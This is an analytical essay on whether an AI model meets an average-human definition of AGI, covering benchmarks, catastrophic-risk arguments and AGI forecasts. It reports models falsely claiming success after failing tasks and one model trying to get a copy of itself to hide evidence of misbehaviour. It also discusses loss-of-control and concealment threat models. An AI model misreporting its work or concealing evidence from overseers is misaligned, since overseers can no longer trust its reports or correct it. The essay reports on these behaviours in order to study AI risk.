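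In *AutomationBench*, Shepard and Salimans (2026) tested agents on office work that involves several apps. Both work at Zapier, which sells software for connecting such apps. The tasks cover sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. In one, two meetings clash, and the agent has to find out which takes priority under company policy, mark the other as rescheduled and post a summary for colleagues. Software checks whether the right data ended up in the right places and gives no partial credit.

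In April 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks. OpenAI reports 41.4% for Astra, compared with 31.4% for Fable 5.1 and 18.1% for its own earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Progress is fast, but Astra still fails more than half of the tasks.

It is unclear how Astra compares with an office worker, because Shepard and Salimans designed the tasks to be difficult for AI models. They made a task harder when models found it too easy, for example by adding irrelevant records or entries with confusingly similar names. They checked that the tasks were solvable by giving models hints, not by asking people to try them. Agents also send requests directly to the apps' programming interfaces, which few office workers know how to do. A fair comparison would let people use the same apps through their ordinary screens.

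Shepard and Salimans also recorded how often a model claimed success after failing. This happened in 72% of Opus 4.7's failures, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. These models all have successors, but anyone testing a newer one should measure the same thing.

Agents' Last Exam covers a wider range of work. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, which Sun and colleagues derived from the US database of occupations. By their count, GDPval covers 16 of these fields and the Remote Labor Index 14. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. One suitable task is to move a running cheetah into a video of a race. But Sun and colleagues accepted only tasks whose results could be checked against clear criteria, so the test is a poor guide to work such as negotiation or therapy.

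The best system in the original results, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed 24.0% of the public tasks. On the easiest group of tasks, it passed 38.1% but averaged 64.7%, because the average includes partial credit. OpenAI reports 59.3% for Astra but doesn't specify which measure this is.

A later leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, gives both measures for 122 public tasks. Astra passes 52 of them (42.6%) and has an average score of 73.1%. The leaderboard also includes models released after Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is first, with 56 tasks passed (45.9%).

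The experts' finished projects show that the work is possible, but not how well an average person in the same job would do it. The reasons for failure are more informative. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code harness and found that about three quarters involved misunderstanding the task or taking the wrong approach. The model often wrote its own scripts instead of using the specialist software the work called for. A new employee might make similar mistakes and learn from a colleague, which is another reason to include a training period like Ng's.

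### Verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

Whether Astra meets the definition depends on the reading. On a lenient reading, it has to match the average adult, with no training for the job, at self-contained tasks from most computer-based jobs. A middle reading replaces the average adult with the average job holder. On a strict reading, the system has to match the average job holder at every job and do the whole job, including calls, learning from colleagues and remembering earlier work. It also has to meet deadlines, and its mistakes can't be more frequent or more serious than the average job holder's. None of the three readings includes cost.

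Only the strict reading takes "every" literally, so Astra fails it if it is worse than the average job holder at a single job. No published test shows this directly, because none has measured average job holders. But Fable 5 failed about 84% of the Remote Labor Index projects. Astra would probably do better, since OpenAI reports that it scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, compared with 48.7% for Fable 5. Even so, Astra is very unlikely to match ordinary freelancers in all 23 categories of work.

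The verdict can also depend on the version of the system. Penetration testers break into companies' networks, with permission, to find weaknesses. At launch, the public version of Astra refused to write proof-of-concept exploits, which this work often requires. Without its safeguards, it scored 100% on one test of writing exploits, so the refusals reflect OpenAI's policy more than the model's ability. The refusals don't count against Astra in the verdicts below, but a judge assessing the product as sold would have to fail it at this job. The verdicts don't apply to successors such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

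| Reading | Verdict | Reason | Missing measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: average adult, self-contained tasks, most jobs | Met | Most adults couldn't do specialist work like GDPval's without training, while a much older model matched or beat experts in 47.6% of comparisons. | Untrained adults' results on a random sample of such tasks, which would probably confirm the verdict |
| Middle: average job holder, self-contained tasks, most jobs | Cannot be told | Models came close to experts on GDPval but did far worse on the longer projects of the Remote Labor Index. There is no comparison between Astra and average job holders. | A blind comparison of Astra with about 20 ordinary job holders in each of 60 randomly chosen jobs |
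| Strict: average job holder, every job, the whole job | Not met | One below-average job is enough to fail, and Fable 5's results make it very unlikely that Astra matches freelancers in every category. | Scores for Astra and a second group of freelancers on the same projects, by category. One clear and repeatable loss would confirm the verdict. |

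## What meeting the definition would say about catastrophic risk

GPT-6 Astra meets a lenient reading of the average-human definition and very probably fails a strict one, but neither verdict depends on how much harm Astra could do. Many people treat the arrival of AGI as a danger signal because writers have warned for years that it could cause a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control. Even a good definition of general intelligence can be a poor guide to when that danger begins.

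### The dispute over the average-human bar

The 2025 forum post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* complains that people define AGI so strictly that almost no human would qualify, present it as a human-level milestone, and then conclude that AGI is far away. According to the post, systems with problem-solving ability well inside the human range already existed, and average human-level reasoning was almost here. A definition that most people meet would make the speed of this progress obvious, especially to people who don't follow the field. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* similarly describes people repeatedly redefining machine intelligence. If they do so after every advance, they can keep denying that AGI has arrived until a system does serious damage.

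The best reply came from the commenter who thought a definition of AGI should exclude most humans. People have spent years reading that AGI might kill everyone, so if somebody announces AGI and means a system with ordinary abilities, they will assume the dangerous system has arrived. The commenter considered the post's "baby AGI" largely irrelevant to those dangers. People who hear that AGI is here and then see nothing terrible happen may also ignore the next warning.

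The post's author answered that the warnings were mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI at or beyond the level of the best humans. Nick Bostrom's book on the subject is titled *Superintelligence*, and *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario, also attributes extinction to superintelligence. The author asked for examples of credible people who expected extinction from mere AGI, and saw little reason to keep using a muddled term when people can easily say what they mean.

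That is a good answer about those two works, but other writers connect severe risks with AGI itself. METR's overview lists biological weapons, cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of control, though it is describing expert-level systems. The commenter is therefore right that many of the warnings concern abilities above an average-human bar, and the post is less convincing about danger than about progress.

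Another commenter explained why the single term "AGI" is now used both for systems that can do ordinary work and for systems with dangerous skills. People had expected that any system with GPT's wide range of abilities would also be able to do the rest of what humans do on a computer. If those abilities had arrived together, it would matter much less whether someone defined AGI by ordinary work or by dangerous skills.

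Sarma and colleagues cite war games from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied greatly depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

### Danger before a system meets the definition

On the strict reading, a system that is worse than the average human at telephone support isn't AGI, however good it is at breaking into networks. *Taboo “human-level intelligence”* points out that an AI doesn't have to be a great composer or art historian to be dangerous.

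Without its safeguards, Astra, for example, writes software exploits extremely well but still fails most of AutomationBench's office tasks. An attacker would care about the exploits. Writing them in a test isn't the same as attacking a defended network, so it doesn't show that Astra could cause a catastrophe, but a judge would have reason to worry about the exploits even if Astra's office work never improved.

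A system can also behave in worrying ways before it meets the definition. GPT-5.6 Sol was even weaker than Astra at office work, yet OpenAI reported that it tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. The incident was not catastrophic, but concealment would help make a more capable system hard to control.

The evidence on biological and chemical weapons is older. According to METR, expert evaluators preferred some models' written plans to those of human experts 72% of the time. The figure comes from OpenAI's report on o1, a 2024 model that few people would now call AGI. Turning even a good plan into a weapon requires obtaining materials and doing laboratory work, which the average-human definition doesn't cover.

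Sarma and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities may come before AGI, however AGI is defined. They note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks that tie extra precautions to specific dangerous capabilities, so the companies don't need to decide whether a model is generally intelligent.

AI research may be the most important single skill. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that once AI systems are as good as human researchers at AI research, progress will probably keep accelerating, because the systems will be improving their successors. AI research is only one of hundreds of computer-based jobs, so a system could match the people who do it, fail at live captioning, and not count as AGI on the strict reading. Other bottlenecks, such as computing power, might prevent this acceleration. But if Aguirre is right, people who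 waited for a system to meet the strict reading could be warned only after the fastest changes had begun.

### Danger after a system meets it

How dangerous a system that meets the definition might be depends on the reference group. If the bar is the average adult, who isn't much of a threat to civilisation, a system can pass without knowing any virology or being able to hack into anything. If the bar is the average person in each job, it has to match the average penetration tester, computational biologist and AI researcher, who all have skills that most people lack.

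Even the average job holder may lack the skill a particular threat requires. Perhaps only a few dozen people could break into a very well defended network, and the average penetration tester isn't one of them. A system that barely meets the definition might be no better than that average tester.

Copying weakens this reassurance. Suppose the average specialist would succeed against such a network in one week out of 1,000. One specialist is a small risk. But if 1,000 copies each try for a week, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

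1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Copies of the same model tend to fail together, so the chance that at least one succeeds is lower than it would be if their attempts were independent. A thousand copies also wouldn't help with a task at which the average specialist could never succeed. Defenders can run copies too, and might find a weakness first. Copying is therefore most worrying when an attacker can make many attempts with few resources, needs only one success, and can recognise it.

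Speed has a similar effect, since a system that works ten times as fast as a person does a week's work in less than a day. Aguirre adds, in a footnote to his chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* on the Keep the Future Human website, that developers can merge neural networks to transfer whole sets of skills between them, and that AI systems can communicate at machine speed. Each new human specialist has to be trained separately. In another footnote, he imagines an organised crime syndicate run by AI that hacks, impersonates and blackmails thousands of victims at once. Ordinary criminals can commit most of these crimes, but they don't have the time to target thousands of people simultaneously.

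The strongest reason not to be reassured by the word "average" is that the system's abilities would be uneven. On the strict reading, average is the minimum for every job, so a system that only just reaches it at its worst job will probably be far above human level at many others, and those may not be harmless. The danger depends mostly on the system's best skills and how they combine.

### Which risks depend on cost

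For a single attack by a government or a rich group, the relevant threshold is human-level ability, regardless of cost. If AI work that would take a person an hour costs $400, $1 million buys the equivalent of 2,500 hours of human work. That is poor value for bookkeeping, but an attacker who can't recruit willing experts might pay that much.

Mass fraud is much more sensitive to price. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and brings in $2,000. If each attempt costs $4 to run, a success costs $4,000 and the fraudster loses money. If the price falls to $0.40, a success costs $400 and the fraud becomes profitable, although the system's ability hasn't changed.

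The risk that a few companies come to control most of the economy also depends on how much AI systems cost compared with human workers. Aguirre fears that AI systems run by a handful of giant firms will absorb huge areas of social and economic activity. But employers have little reason to hand work over to systems that cost ten times as much as staff.

It is less clear whether a high running cost would reduce the risk of losing control of a system. The cost wouldn't stop a system running on stolen computers, because someone else would be paying. But the system would still need the hardware, and if it needed a great deal of computing power, it could run fewer copies and would be easier to notice.

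### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre considers "human-level" too vague to define AGI and proposes judging three properties together instead: autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). His full AGI would match or exceed the most capable humans on all three. He argues that this combination makes people so effective, and that AI with all three could replace them wholesale.

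Keep the Future Human argues that systems with only one of the properties are usually the least problematic, and that systems with two are more widely useful but riskier. The first three rows below are Aguirre's examples, and the last two apply his properties to readings of the average-human definition.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bot that bids in auctions | High | Low | Low |
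| A small language model | Low | High | Low |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Low | Low | High |
| One that passes the lenient reading | Hardly tested | Most computer-based jobs, as self-contained tasks | At least the average adult's |
| One that passes the strict reading | Enough to hold a job | Every computer-based job | At least the average job holder's, probably far higher in places |

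The lenient reading is a poor warning sign largely because it hardly tests autonomy. A system can pass by answering well-prepared requests while people decide what to ask and what to do with the answers. The strict reading requires the system to set priorities and remember earlier work for months, which is much closer to the combination that worries Aguirre.

In a table, Aguirre calls general-purpose systems at the average human level "AGI [weak]" and gives o1 and Claude 3.5 as examples. He writes that people have absorbed such systems fairly smoothly because most users experience them as a smart but limited temp. That experience supports the view that average performance on separate tasks isn't enough to create catastrophic danger. It is weaker evidence about the strict reading of the definition, since neither model could hold a job.

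A developer could make a system safer by limiting one or more of the three properties, for example by narrowing the system's scope or requiring human approval for its actions. Aguirre wants strict liability for harm caused by systems that score high on all three, and legal protection for developers who build more limited ones.

But his approach still requires someone to decide how much autonomy is "high". It can also make a narrow system look safer than it is. An autonomous system with expert skill in attacking power grids has only two of the properties, but being bad at unrelated work such as bookkeeping would not make it less dangerous. For threats like that, a test of the specific skill is better than either definition.

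### What the definition does to forecasts

People also use AGI forecasts to judge how long they have to prepare, and the published dates are decades apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses one of the strictest definitions. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

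The institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median answer in both groups was 80%. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

The condition makes these dates earlier than unconditional estimates would be. Combining the median answers gives only a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%) and a 50% chance by about 2057. This calculation is rough because the medians may come from different people.

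Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two easier questions. An early wording of the one about "weakly general" AI, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily complete. One system has to:

- pass a Turing test good enough to win a particular chatbot prize
- score at least 90% on questions about what ambiguous pronouns refer to
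- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play.

The question about the "first general AI system" is harder. According to Longterm Wiki, its tests only have to be ones that at least some humans can complete. They include general robotic abilities and a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose the machine. Longterm Wiki also lists high scores on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, and APPS, a set of programming problems.

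| Question | Forecasters | Asked | Median | Range (25% to 75%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | About 1,800 users | October 2026 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | About 1,900 users | October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, if before 2100 | AI experts | April–May 2026 | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 |
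| Forecasting Research Institute, if before 2100 | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047 | Not given in the institute's post |

The two Metaculus questions come closest to showing how the definition alone affects forecasts, because they are on the same site and probably share many forecasters. The forecast for the question with harder tests is about three years later. Much of that gap may be due to robotics, which the average-human definition doesn't require. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* considers the harder definition too demanding because it includes robotics, but also too easy because a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs.

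Forecasts also differ between groups using the same definition. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI, as Metaculus defines it, by 2048. Metaculus users now give the same chance by March 2028, twenty years earlier. Part of that gap comes from who was forecasting, because Metaculus seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI. Part also comes from what has happened since the superforecasters answered, which was before ChatGPT.

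When a forecast was made can matter more than the definition it uses. The same rough calculation puts the 2026 experts' 25% point in about 2042, six years earlier than the 2022 superforecasters' date, even though the experts were judging a much stricter standard of professional work.

Metaculus forecasts have moved a lot in 2026 alone. A mid-year copy of the site's question list had weakly general AI arriving in June 2028, about nine months later than the October forecast. Sarma and colleagues put the site's AGI forecast at about 2033 early in the year, and it is now November 2030. These shifts don't prove that people changed their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* warns that a group's forecast can change just because different people are taking part.

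Experts also disagree when they answer the same question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. For example, experts were asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. A quarter of them gave at least 81% and another quarter at most 30%, according to Sarma and colleagues.

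Some evidence suggests that the panel underestimates the pace of progress. In the 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed. One measure of software work is weak evidence about other occupations, but it is a reason to suspect that some of the twenty-year gap between the institute's 2050 and Metaculus's 2030 comes from differences between the forecasters rather than between the questions. Asking the same people both questions would show how much.

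None of these questions gives a date for meeting the average-human definition. The institute's question comes closest in the jobs it covers. Its date would be earlier if the bar were the average job holder instead of the 90th percentile, but later if AI had to do the whole job instead of 90% of the tasks.

Forecasts that start from AGI can also seem to contradict each other. Metaculus users expect weakly general AI in September 2027 and superintelligence 28.1 months after it. Together these forecasts put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before users expect the first general AI system. Medians can't strictly be added, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question. But that order is also possible, because a system could be brilliant at intellectual work and still fail the robotics test in the general AI question.

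On another Metaculus question, 168 forecasters gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. That number is hard to use without knowing which definition of AGI they had in mind, and they could not be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

Forecasters can estimate the risk of catastrophe without deciding whether the AI responsible would match the average human at every computer-based job. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, the panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, both from any cause and from AI directly.
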